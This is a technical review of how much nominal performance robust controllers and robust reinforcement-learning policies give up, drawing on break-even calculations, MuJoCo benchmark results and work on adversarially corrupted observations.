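# What robust controllers give up: measured performance loss in benchmarks, robots and process control

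## What is measured when a robust controller loses performance

Robust control is the design of controllers that keep working when the real system differs from the model used to design them. A controller, broadly, is any rule that turns measurements into actions, such as the software that sets a drone's rotor speeds, the program that opens a valve on a chemical reactor, or the neural network that drives a walking robot's joints. The model is always somewhat wrong, since payloads shift, floors get slippery, and catalysts age. Engineers can prepare a controller for such errors, but it then usually performs worse when the model is right. For example, a robot trained for ice will probably take short steps on dry concrete too.

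Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how large it is, how much the preparation helps in bad conditions, and how often those conditions occur. Measuring any of these requires a few definitions.

### Policies, returns and models

Much of the work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines by its states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and transition probabilities. At each step the controller observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to its next state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the rule for picking actions, and it may use the current state alone or everything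 observed so far.

The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. Theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that the sum stays finite. If P stands for the transition probabilities, the expected return is

J(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The nominal model P₀ is the designer's single best description of the system. The nominal condition is the setting which that model describes, with no disturbance or parameter change added, and J(π, P₀) is the nominal return. Ordinary design solves the nominal problem:

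maximize J(π, P₀) over all policies π.

Robust design replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, the range of models or disturbances that the controller must withstand. Grand-Clément's example starts from a finite record of past transitions. The observed frequencies supply P₀, and the set admits every model whose probabilities lie within some distance of those frequencies, with more room where the record is thin. The robust problem is then

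maximize, over all policies π, the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in the uncertainty set.

One can read this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the model under which it performs worst. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy's true return is no lower than its computed worst case. This guarantee doesn't specify how far above the worst case the policy will perform under ordinary conditions. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) formulates the same max-min problem with an adversary that corrupts the controller's observations, actions or rewards instead of choosing the model.

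Three neighbouring methods have different objectives, so their losses mean slightly different things. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes domain randomization as training on models drawn at random from the set and maximizing the average return, so a terrible model counts only as often as it is drawn. An agent trained on conditional value at risk (CVaR) maximizes the mean return over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It usually trains under one model, which makes it cautious about bad luck more than about a wrong model. Robust model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimizes a short plan on a model and applies the first step, while requiring limits such as a maximum temperature to hold for every disturbance in the set.

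Objectives that mix average and bad-case performance are common. BROIL, a method described in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023), maximizes a weighted average of mean return and CVaR, so the user can set the level of caution with one number. Xu and colleagues also cover distributionally robust methods, in which the designer has some information about how likely the various models are, and report that these methods tend to yield less conservative policies.

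### Cost, protection and the break-even frequency

The performance loss from robustness, C, is the nominal return of a non-robust comparison policy minus that of the robust policy. The protection gain, G, is the robust policy's return minus the comparison policy's when both are run in a stated bad condition.

| | Nominal condition | Bad condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 100 | 20 |
| Robust policy | 85 | 60 |
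| Difference | C = 15 | G = 40 |

Suppose a share p of episodes falls in the bad condition and the remainder in the nominal one. Switching to the robust policy loses C in each nominal episode and gains G in each bad one, so the average change per episode is pG − (1 − p)C. The change is positive when

p > C / (C + G).

The right-hand side is the break-even frequency of bad episodes, here 15/55, or about 27%. If one episode in ten is bad, the ordinary policy averages 92 and the robust one 82.5. If four in ten are bad, the robust policy does better, averaging 75 against 68.

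Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* gives the numbers needed to calculate a break-even frequency for a small textbook problem. A machine wears out over time, and the operator can replace it at a known cost or keep running it at a cost known only to within an interval, which widens with wear. The policy that minimizes nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The fully robust policy lowers the worst-case cost to 25.68 but raises the nominal cost to 18.76. The increase in nominal cost, C, is therefore 1.97, the reduction in worst-case cost, G, is 3.60, and the break-even frequency is about 35%. In the worst case, every running cost is at the top of its interval, which seems unlikely to happen a third of the time. When Xu and Mannor drew running costs uniformly from the intervals 300 times, the policies tuned to the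 nominal costs did well on average and did badly only on measures that heavily penalize large deviations.

Xu and Mannor's main point is that a designer can choose a policy between the purely nominal and fully robust extremes. They maximize λ times nominal performance plus (1 − λ) times worst-case performance, and compute the solutions for every λ between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, the resulting curve bends so that the first units of nominal loss bring the largest gains in worst-case performance. A policy partway along the curve therefore has a break-even frequency no higher than that of the fully robust policy, and usually lower. A published pair of C and G is one point on such a curve.

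The formula assumes two conditions, although there are many in reality, and it assumes that only average return matters. It also assumes that the return reflects the full damage from a failure, but reward functions in simulators seldom include the price of the robot. Suppose the ordinary policy's 20 in the table reflects a crash that destroys hardware worth 1,000 on the same scale. G is then 1,040, and the break-even frequency drops from 27% to about 1.4%.

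Papers often report each policy's "worst case" as its lowest return over the set of models. Two policies may reach their lowest returns on different models, such as one with a heavy payload and one with a slippery floor. The difference between these returns is a legitimate comparison of guarantees, but it doesn't measure the protection gained in any one condition, so it can't be weighed by how often a single condition occurs. The machine-maintenance problem avoids this because high running costs are the worst case for every policy.

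Process engineers call C the price of robustness, a term that Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, credit to Bertsimas and Sim. Some choices in a chemical plant, such as the size of a column, are fixed once the plant is built, while others, such as a reflux ratio or a temperature, remain adjustable. Schwientek and colleagues therefore hold the robust plant design fixed and re-optimize the adjustable settings for the nominal scenario before recording the loss. Without this step, the measured loss would include the effect of operating settings that no sensible operator would keep. They compute a separate loss for each objective, since a plant may give up some quality, money and energy at once.

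### Why exact robustness cannot beat exact optimization

Let π_N maximize nominal return over some class of policies, and let π_R be a policy from the same class that solves the robust problem. Then

J(π_R, P₀) ≤ max over π of J(π, P₀) = J(π_N, P₀),

because π_R is one of the policies over which the maximum runs. Hence C ≥ 0.

This proof requires only that both policies come from the same class, that the reward is the same, and that the ordinary policy is truly optimal. It holds regardless of how large the set is or what the adversary may do. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), a work on moving hospital patients into intensive care, gives a stronger form of the inequality that holds from every starting state.

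C can equal zero when several policies tie for the best nominal return and one of them performs better than the others when conditions change. It can also equal zero when the ordinary policy is already as robust as any policy can be, but then there is no protection to gain. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) contains an example close to the second case. Under one of its two uncertainty sets, the ordinary and robust policies have the same worst-case return to two decimals, 90.04. Under the other, the robust policy improves the worst case slightly, from 85.46 to 86.62.

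Unless the two policies are tied for the optimum, an experiment in which a robust policy matches or beats the ordinary one in the nominal condition is mostly evidence that the ordinary policy was not the optimum the proof requires, because its training stopped too early or settled on a mediocre solution. A milder version of this happens when disturbances during training act as a regularizer, keeping the learner from fitting accidental details and so helping it find a better policy than undisturbed training does. Such a result can be useful to an engineer, who has to work with the optimizer at hand, but it does not show that robustness involves no loss of nominal performance. With few training runs, chance can also produce a negative C.

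A robust controller sometimes appears to give up nothing because the comparison uses a different measure of performance. Zouitine and colleagues found that M2TD3, a max-min method, beat its ordinary counterpart both in the worst case and on average across the uncertainty set. But the ordinary policy had trained only on the reference model, and an average over changed models measures average-case return. The inequality concerns nominal return, so it allows this result.

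Regularization can also distort the measurement in the opposite direction. Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping actions somewhat random. Maximizing return plus this bonus is equivalent to solving a robust problem with uncertain rewards, where the weight on the bonus sets the size of the uncertainty set (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Zouitine and colleagues make a similar remark about soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm with such a bonus. If the "non-robust" comparison policy was trained with one of these algorithms, it has already given up some performance for robustness, and the measured C is too small.

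### Where a measured loss comes from

A positive C can come from the max-min objective itself, from an uncertainty set wider than the real variation, or from an optimizer that failed to find the policy it was searching for. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a single pair of scores is not enough to identify the cause.

A robust controller can lose nominal return even with a correct uncertainty set and a perfect optimizer. The max-min objective gives the nominal model no special weight, so its solution has a lower nominal return wherever this raises the minimum. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the policy can learn as it runs. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a rewarding state and the other to a worthless one, without being told which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy given the correct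 action earns 4.74. The best robust policy without memory chooses by coin flip every time and earns half as much, 2.37. A robust policy with memory flips a coin only once, then repeats or switches its action depending on the result. It earns 4.29, losing return only because the first guess may be wrong. A robust controller that can identify its conditions may therefore give up far less than a fixed one facing the same uncertainty set.

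The max-min objective can also waste return. Grand-Clément proves that a policy may solve the max-min problem and still be dominated, which means that another policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. In his example with two models, no policy can guarantee a return above 1, but the policies that guarantee 1 earn between 1 and 2 under the second model. If the second model is nominal, where the best achievable return is 4, C is between 2 and 3 depending on which robust policy the solver finds. The ordinary policy is not unique either, since two candidates both earn 4 in the nominal model but earn 0 and 0.5 in the other. The break-even frequency therefore ranges from 67% to 86%, even though the problem is the same and is solved exactly. At least one max-min policy is always undominated, and breaking ties in favour of the highest total return across the models ensures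 that the chosen robust policy is one of these.

The more familiar complaint is probably that the uncertainty set is too wide. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the main challenge of robust optimization as constructing a set that is tractable but not excessively conservative, and Xu and Mannor object that designers often choose its size by some ad hoc criterion. The size can be expressed as a radius, the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed from the nominal distribution, where the divergence is a common measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The economics survey takes a nominal distribution of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 over four states. A radius of 0.1 admits a mild shift to 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, but excludes a distribution that puts half the weight on each of the first two states. Putting all the probability on an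 outcome of nominal probability q gives a divergence of log(1/q), so at a radius of about 2.3 the adversary can make even the rarest of the four states certain. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) identifies this threshold as the point where the robust problem becomes a worst-path problem. The nominal probabilities then no longer matter, and the policy is optimized for the worst possible sequence of events. At small radii the problem approaches ordinary reinforcement learning.

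The shape of the set matters as well as its size. To keep the computation manageable, most methods let the adversary choose the worst transition in each state independently of the others. Real errors tend to be linked, since a robot that is heavier than modeled is heavier in every posture. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) points out that the standard solution is tailored to all the worst cases occurring at once, and that the trade-off in choosing the set's size is especially sharp when the designer ignores links between the real uncertainties.

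In simulated benchmarks, the width of the uncertainty range is a setting. The suite of Zouitine and colleagues varies the torso mass of a four-legged robot from 0.1 to 3.0 around a reference value of 0.33, and the mass of a pendulum's pole from 1 to 31 around a reference of 4.9. Few builders are unsure of their own robot's mass by a factor of nine. The performance loss measured over such a range is accurate for that range, but it may be a poor guide to the loss from protecting a particular machine against the variation it will meet.

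Failed optimization may well be a large source of the measured loss. In adversarial training, the policy and an adversary improve in small alternating steps. Zouitine and colleagues warn that the pair can converge to a point that does not solve the max-min problem, and the resulting policy may then have given up nominal return without gaining the intended protection. This failure is hard to check for because, as Grand-Clément shows, even evaluating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all instances. Experimenters therefore report the lowest return over the conditions they tried, though the true worst case may be lower.

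A simple control experiment would help separate the loss caused by the optimizer from the loss caused by the uncertainty set. It would use the robust training method with the set shrunk to the nominal model alone. The exact robust problem is then the same as the nominal one, so any remaining loss must come from the optimizer. Widening the set step by step would show how much each increase reduces performance, and records of how the real system varies would show where to stop.

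### What different kinds of evidence can show

Exact solutions, as in the maintenance example, rule out failed optimization, but the problems are tiny. Simulated benchmarks scale up to walking and running machines. The experimenter controls the simulator, so the nominal condition is known exactly and both C and G can be measured over many episodes. However, the benchmark's designers choose the bad conditions, and every score also reflects imperfect training. Benchmarks that corrupt a controller's observations share these properties, except that the physics stays nominal and only the measurements are wrong. Experiments on risk-averse agents mostly concern chance under a fixed model, so they measure how much mean return an agent gives up to improve the lower tail of its returns.

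Hardware trials have the opposite strengths. When a drone flies a course or a robot crosses a lawn, the disturbances are real, so nobody has to guess the width of the uncertainty set. But a physical machine never matches its model exactly, so there is no nominal condition in which to measure C. The nearest substitute is an undisturbed run in the laboratory. Experimenters run few trials, and because crashes are expensive, they may avoid the conditions where G would be largest.

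Studies of robust predictive control in chemical plants are also mostly simulations, but they report the loss in practical units such as yield, energy or money. Much of this loss comes from back-off, the distance a controller keeps from a constraint to allow for uncertainty, which engineers can often calculate before any simulation or experiment. For road vehicles and mobile robots, the loss tends to appear as lower speed or longer routes and the protection as fewer collisions, so weighing them requires a judgement about how much extra travel time is acceptable to avoid a collision.

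These experiments can't measure p, the fraction of episodes in which the bad condition occurs, because the experimenter chooses how often it appears. Testing a controller in ten bad conditions and one nominal condition sets a proportion that may be very different from the one in actual operation. Estimating p requires operating records that show how often the wind exceeded the design value, a sensor failed, or a safety system had to step in. With C = 15 and G = 40, the robust policy has a much lower average return if the bad condition occurs in 2% of episodes, but a much higher one if it occurs in half of them.

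## Simulated benchmarks with changed physics

Much of the evidence on robust learning comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train jointed bodies to run, hop or stand up. They can change the physics by editing a number, such as the mass of a torso or the friction of the floor, and a fall damages nothing. They can therefore test one policy on a thousand altered bodies, which no robotics laboratory could do with physical robots.

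The usual simulated robots are HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs; Hopper, which has one leg; Walker, which has two; Ant, which has four; and a humanoid that starts on the ground. The first four earn reward by moving forward, while the humanoid's task, HumanoidStandup, is to get up and stay up.

### How the methods train

Most of these comparisons build on two ordinary algorithms, DDPG and TD3, which each train two kinds of neural network. The actor maps the current state to an action, and the critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Every update corrects the critic using recorded rewards, then shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. TD3 is newer and more stable than DDPG. The non-robust comparison policy is TD3 trained only on a body's reference masses and friction.

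Domain randomization uses the same procedure but changes the data. Before each episode, the simulator draws new mass and friction values, usually uniformly from the permitted ranges, and keeps them fixed until the episode ends.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) adds a second learner, an adversary that gains reward whenever the first learner loses it. In the original version, the adversary applies forces to the body at every time step. On Hopper it pushes the foot, so the policy has to learn to land while being pushed sideways.

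Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the actions instead. In their probabilistic version, PR-MDP, the adversary takes over the controls completely with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, NR-MDP, it always contributes a share, and the body receives the action

(1 − α)a + αā,

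where a is the policy's choice and ā the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues liken PR-MDP to a sudden push and NR-MDP to a steady force of the kind that extra weight would produce. The designer only has to choose α, with no list of masses and ranges, and at α = 0 the problem is the ordinary one. The price of this convenience is that some changes in physics have no equivalent among disturbed actions.

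PR-MDP is mathematically easier than NR-MDP. It always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, and Tessler and colleagues prove that a simple scheme converges to the solution. The scheme repeatedly finds the best policy against the current adversary, then shifts the adversary part of the way towards its most damaging reply. An optimal NR-MDP policy may have to randomize, which a DDPG actor cannot do, so the neural-network version of NR-MDP can miss the robust optimum even with unlimited training.

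Max-min TD3 (M2TD3) gives the adversary control of the masses and friction. Its critic takes the physical parameters p as an extra input, so Q(s, a, p) estimates the return from action a in state s on a body with those parameters. The adversary adjusts p to lower Q, and the actor adjusts its action to raise Q at that p. Because the critic learns how return varies with p, the adversary can follow the gradient of Q instead of testing parameter values one by one.

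### Raw scores in the 2024 suite

Zouitine and colleagues compared all of these methods except PR-MDP in their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. They varied floor friction, torso mass and a thigh mass on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and the masses of three body parts on Ant and HumanoidStandup. Every method was a modification of TD3 and was trained for five million steps, with ten random seeds. They ran five test episodes per seed at every point on a uniform grid of parameter values, with the physics fixed within each episode. The table gives the average return over the grid, then the return at the worst grid point.

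| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 7,501 / 20 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 1,688 / 245 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 4,611 / 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
| RARL | 4,651 / 960 | 207 / −212 | 276 / 170 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 2,493 / 360 |
| NR-MDP | 4,198 / −745 | 1,389 / −819 | 340 / 6 | 92,972 / 48,318 | 1,501 / 16 |
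| TD3 | 2,600 / −124 | 2,351 / −546 | 733 / 69 | 100,533 / 64,577 | 2,965 / 114 |

M2TD3 loses no average performance compared with TD3, which trained only on the reference body. Randomization is the fairer comparison because it had access to the same range as M2TD3. M2TD3's average is lower than randomization's on every body, by 1% on HumanoidStandup, 7% on Walker, 26% on Ant, 29% on Hopper and 35% on HalfCheetah.

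RARL did much worse. On HalfCheetah its average is 91% below TD3's, and the only gain was a worst case of −212 instead of −546. It also averages below TD3 on Hopper and Walker. Zouitine and colleagues describe HumanoidStandup as the one exception, but in their own scores RARL also beats TD3 on Ant, averaging 4,651 against 2,600.

NR-MDP has a lower worst case than TD3 on all five bodies and a lower average on four, so by this measure it lost return without gaining protection. The comparison is rather hard on NR-MDP, which was trained with disturbed actions on the reference body and then tested on bodies with very different masses. Still, the result would have disappointed a designer who chose it hoping that training with disturbed actions would also protect against wrong masses.

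### How much the worst case has to matter

Choosing between M2TD3 and randomization means weighing a lower average against a higher minimum. Suppose a designer scores each policy by (1 − w) times its average-case return plus w times its worst-case return. M2TD3 then overtakes randomization when

w > average-case loss / (average-case loss + worst-case gain).

On Ant the loss is 1,923 and the gain is 2,303, so the break-even weight is 46%. The same calculation also applies to a second set of scores, which the developers of M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues, obtained with the same three-parameter ranges. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reprints these scores.

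| Body | Average-case loss | Worst-case gain | Break-even weight, suite | Break-even weight, Tanabe's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup | 1,341 | 7,014 | 16% | M2TD3 ahead on both |
| Walker | 300 | 896 | 25% | 25% |
| Ant | 1,923 | 2,303 | 46% | 70% |
| Hopper | 495 | 29 | 94.5% | about 90% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,169 | −180 | never | never |

The reprinted Hopper scores are listed without units. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that the averages are in thousands and the worst cases in hundreds, which seems likely from their sizes.

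These weights differ from the introduction's break-even frequencies because the average already includes the worst grid point and the two policies may fail on different bodies. A weight of 46% means that the designer cares almost as much about the worst body as about the entire grid. Few applications call for that much weight on the worst case, although a regulator who must approve every unit of a product might come close to using it.

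The bodies rank in the same order in both sets of runs, which is some reassurance because the individual numbers are noisy. In the suite, M2TD3's worst-case return is 2,214 on Walker, with a standard deviation of 1,330 across seeds, and 71,901 on HumanoidStandup, with a standard deviation of 24,317. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives a rough idea of which results would hold with ten more seeds. The average-case loss is many standard errors from zero on Ant and HalfCheetah and more than four on Hopper. The worst-case gain is clear only on Ant. Walker's gain is a little under two standard errors, and Hopper's gain of 29 is less than half of one. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, M2TD3 therefore gave up about a third of the average return with no detectable gain in the worst case.

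Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the HalfCheetah result occurs because the body is well balanced and already handles changes in mass and friction, so worst-case training can add little.

Even the clear result on Ant depends on who ran the code. M2TD3's worst-case return there was 2,323 in the suite but only about 100 in Tanabe's runs, assuming those scores are in thousands. M2TD3 beat TD3 throughout the suite, but in Tanabe's runs its average was below TD3's on three of eleven parameter sets. The shortfalls, calculated from the normalized scores, were about 16% on three-parameter Ant, 26% on three-parameter Hopper and 6% on a two-parameter version of HumanoidStandup.

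### The missing nominal return

The suite reports no nominal return for any method, so nobody can calculate C from it. The grid average is a poor substitute because the reference body often sits near the edge of the grid. HalfCheetah's reference friction is 0.4 in a range from 0.1 to 4.0, so more than 90% of the range has higher friction than the floor TD3 trained on. One of Ant's front legs has a reference mass of 0.04 and a maximum of 3.0, which is 75 times as much. Hopper's listed reference torso mass is 3.53, but the range stops at 3.0, so the nominal body lies outside the uncertainty set and appears in neither the training on that set nor the evaluation.

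One other experiment in the suite hints at how much the nominal scores might differ from the grid averages. Zouitine and colleagues ran each NR-MDP policy against its own adversary, which corrupts the actions but leaves the body at its reference values. The HalfCheetah policy scored 10,990 under attack, compared with an average of 1,389 over the grid. On Hopper the figures were 3,140 and 340. A policy can evidently do very well near the reference body and still score poorly on the grid.

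TD3 trained only on the reference body, so it probably does well there too. If so, M2TD3 could have a large C against TD3 while beating it in every cell of the table. Running each finished policy on the reference body for a few hundred episodes would settle this, and would take very little computing compared with training.

### Where robust training raised nominal return

When Tessler and colleagues tested without disturbances, both PR-MDP and NR-MDP received higher rewards than ordinary DDPG in most of the MuJoCo tasks. The robust versions must therefore have corrected some weakness in DDPG's training.

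Two follow-up experiments by Tessler and colleagues suggest what the weakness was. In the first, they included the adversary in the learning calculation but did not let it change the actions the body took during data collection. NR-MDP kept nearly all of its advantage, so the benefit seems to come from the objective, which acts as a regularizer. PR-MDP also needed the adversary to change the actions themselves. In the second, they removed exploration noise, the random variation a learner adds to its actions to discover better ones. PR-MDP still beat the DDPG baseline on Hopper, presumably because an adversary that takes control one step in ten forces the learner into unfamiliar states anyway.

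Tuning may account for part of the gain. Tessler and colleagues searched on Hopper over five values of α, four ratios of actor updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration noise, with five seeds for each configuration. Ordinary DDPG has no α or update ratio, so it had far fewer configurations to try and less chance of a high score by luck. They then used the chosen settings on the other bodies without retuning, which makes those results more convincing than the ones on Hopper.

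The exception was the inverted pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, where PR-MDP did worse than the non-robust policy. The paper offers two possible explanations: the settings came from Hopper and may not suit the pendulum, or the adversary was so strong that the policy never learned to balance. In a separate test, giving the adversary more updates than the actor also reduced performance, although in theory the order of play makes no difference for PR-MDP. Both results look like failed optimization, in which the policy earns a lower return because the adversary is too strong during training.

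It is unclear whether the gain in nominal return would hold against a stronger baseline. The suite's version of NR-MDP, built on TD3 instead of DDPG, performed poorly on changed bodies, but there are no nominal scores to show whether the gain remained.

### Softer and slower adversaries

A max-min objective that is too pessimistic can be softened. Tanabe's results for SoftM2TD3, a variant of M2TD3 with a softened minimum, are mixed. On three-parameter Ant, it recovered about a third of the average performance that M2TD3 had lost relative to randomization. On HalfCheetah, it recovered 13% of that loss and also raised the worst case from 0.93 to 1.53 thousand. On Hopper, it lowered both the average and the worst case.

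Restricting how fast the adversary can act has worked much better. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, object that existing methods let the adversary make a torso heavy at one moment and light at the next, although real machines wear slowly or pick up a load and keep it. Their constraint is

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L,

where ψ is the vector of masses and friction, rescaled so that each range runs from 0 to 1. They train with L = 0.001. Over an episode of 1,000 steps the adversary can then move one parameter across its full range at most once.

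With this constraint, M2TD3's average on HalfCheetah rises from 4,001 to 8,468, and its worst case from 2,032 to 3,287. On Hopper, Walker and HumanoidStandup, the constrained version also beats both M2TD3 and randomization on each measure, though the worst-case gain on HumanoidStandup is tiny compared with the spread between seeds. On Ant, the average rises to 7,367, close to randomization's 7,501, but the worst case drops from 2,323 to −271. Ant was the only body on which M2TD3 had clearly protected against the worst case, and the constraint removes that protection. The baseline scores in this work are identical to those in the suite, so it adds new methods to the same experiment and doesn't independently confirm the old results.

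Randomization trains for the same average that the grid measures, so a perfectly trained randomized policy would score at least as high as any other policy with the same inputs. The constrained version of M2TD3 has the same inputs but scores 37% higher on HalfCheetah and 63% higher on Hopper, so randomization must have been well short of its optimum after five million steps. M2TD3's 35% loss on HalfCheetah is therefore an underestimate, since the attainable average is at least 8,468 and M2TD3 reaches less than half of it.

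Zouitine and colleagues also gave the policy the true masses and friction. This helped unconstrained M2TD3 only modestly, raising its HalfCheetah average from 4,001 to 4,930, a smaller gain than the introduction's coin-flip example would suggest. With the constraint, the same information raised the average from 8,468 to 9,537. Most of the loss on HalfCheetah therefore seems to come from preparing for physics that changes abruptly, and comparatively little from not knowing the masses and friction.

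In a further test, the bad condition was a fresh adversary, trained for five million steps against each finished policy, that could shift the parameters by only 0.001 per step. Against this slow adversary, M2TD3 scored lower than randomization on all five bodies, for example 3,671 versus 4,986 on HalfCheetah. If slow drift is the danger a designer faces, M2TD3's protection gain over randomization is negative, and no frequency of bad episodes would justify choosing it.

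### Training on one bad body at a time

Incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), which Zouitine and colleagues propose in their work on static problems, replaces the simultaneous training of controller and adversary with alternating steps. It trains an ordinary policy on one body, searches for the body on which the current policy does worst, trains another ordinary policy for that body, and repeats. In each state, the combined controller acts on the lowest of these policies' value estimates. In states where none of them is well trained, it falls back on a policy trained with domain randomization.

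One example is a small grid in which an agent can reach its goal through three corridors. Wind blows the agent back with probability α in the shortest corridor, α³ in the middle one and α⁶ in the longest, where α can be anything up to 0.5. At that limit the probabilities are 50%, 12.5% and 1.6%, so the detour is worth taking. The robust policy still takes the detour when the wind is calm, so it uses more steps than it needs to. IWOCS found the worst wind after two rounds and reached the same value as an exact robust solver.

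On the MuJoCo bodies, IWOCS had a higher average return than both randomization and M2TD3 on nine of eleven parameter sets, the exceptions being the two Ant versions. Its worst-case return on three-parameter Hopper was about 4.5 times M2TD3's. However, IWOCS builds on soft actor-critic, while M2TD3 builds on TD3. Soft actor-critic trained only on the reference body, with no robust method, already had twice M2TD3's worst-case return on that task. It did badly on most other bodies without a robust method, so the choice of base algorithm explains a good part of the Hopper result but little of the rest.

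A high average return did not always come with a high worst-case return. On three-parameter HalfCheetah, IWOCS had a worst-case return of 0.25 thousand, against 0.93 thousand for M2TD3 and 1.09 thousand for randomization. It also needed between 64% and 122% more computing time than plain soft actor-critic for the same number of simulated steps, which the return figures do not reflect.

### A budget for pessimism

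A recent method makes the degree of pessimism an explicit budget. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, allow the adversary any distribution over next states within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the nominal one. Searching over all such distributions directly is impractical, but the worst expected value has an equivalent form with one unknown number, η:

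worst expected value = max over η > 0 of [ −(1/η) log E(e^(−ηV)) − ε/η ].

Here V is the value of the next state and E is the expectation under the nominal model. The exponential gives extra weight to low values, and a larger η increases that weight.

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its nominal expected value is 9. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to about 26%, which lowers the expected value to 7.4. If its budget were unlimited, the adversary would make the bad state certain and lower the value to 0. Kim and Sreenath point out that taking the minimum over a sample of m next states, a common shortcut, amounts to allowing a divergence of log m. For ten samples that is 2.3, or 23 times the budget in this example, so a method that uses the shortcut guards against much larger changes than its designer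 specified.

Solving for η at every step would be slow, so they train a network to predict it. They also keep a collection of simulated bodies and train more often on those where the policy currently does badly, with a second divergence budget limiting how far the weights on the bodies can shift. If that budget is zero, the weights stay at their starting values, and if those are equal, the method is plain domain randomization. If the budget is large enough, all the weight goes to the worst body, as in a max-min method. The designer can therefore choose any point between these two approaches, which the suite compares as alternatives.

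Kim and Sreenath report that their method outperforms robust baselines on unfamiliar physics and preserves performance on the physics it trained with. Because the policy collects its experience in the nominal environment, the second claim comes closer than anything in the 2024 suite to a report that C is about zero. But the claim is about trained networks, and a C near zero could mean either that a small budget caused little loss or that the undisturbed baseline had room to improve, as it did for Tessler and colleagues. Running the control experiment proposed in the introduction on this method, with a budget that starts at zero, would distinguish the two explanations.

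## Simulated benchmarks with corrupted observations

A policy can also fail because its measurements are wrong, even when the body behaves exactly as modeled. For example, a joint sensor may drift, or an attacker may tamper with a GPS signal. Benchmarks for this problem use many of the same MuJoCo bodies but keep their masses and friction at the reference values. Most of the experiments also include runs without corruption, so C can be calculated directly from their scores, which is not possible with the 2024 suite.

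### The state-adversarial setting

Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined the standard form of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). At each step, an adversary shows the policy a false state ŝ in place of the body's true state s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the body moves from s. Each measurement in ŝ must be within a bound ε of its true value. In the MuJoCo tasks, experimenters first rescale the measurements so that one bound suits both angles and speeds, and ε is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. In video games, ε = 1/255 lets the adversary change each pixel by at most one brightness level.

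In an example with three states, the policy that is optimal without disturbances takes one action in the first state and a different one in the other two. An adversary can reduce its return to zero by making the first state look like the second and the other two look like the first. A policy that acts at random has a lower return when observations are accurate, but it ignores them, so the adversary cannot mislead it and its return stays above zero.

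Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage an adversary can do:

nominal return − attacked return ≤ K × D.

Here D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted false one. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected the constant K to 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.99, K is 20,000R. No two returns can differ by more than 200R, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01. Researchers have mainly used the bound to decide what to penalize during training.

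### Penalties for sensitive policies

One family of defenses adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × robustness penalty.

Zhang and colleagues derived their penalty, which later work calls SA-Reg, directly from the bound. For each state the body visits, the method searches for the false state within ε that changes the policy's action most, then penalizes that change.

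Suppose a hopping robot should push off when its foot touches the floor and fold its leg when the foot is slightly higher. If the two heights are within ε of each other, SA-Reg makes the two actions more alike, so the robot pushes too weakly and folds too little. A policy that takes the same action everywhere has a penalty of zero, so with a very large λ the robot would stop responding to its sensors.

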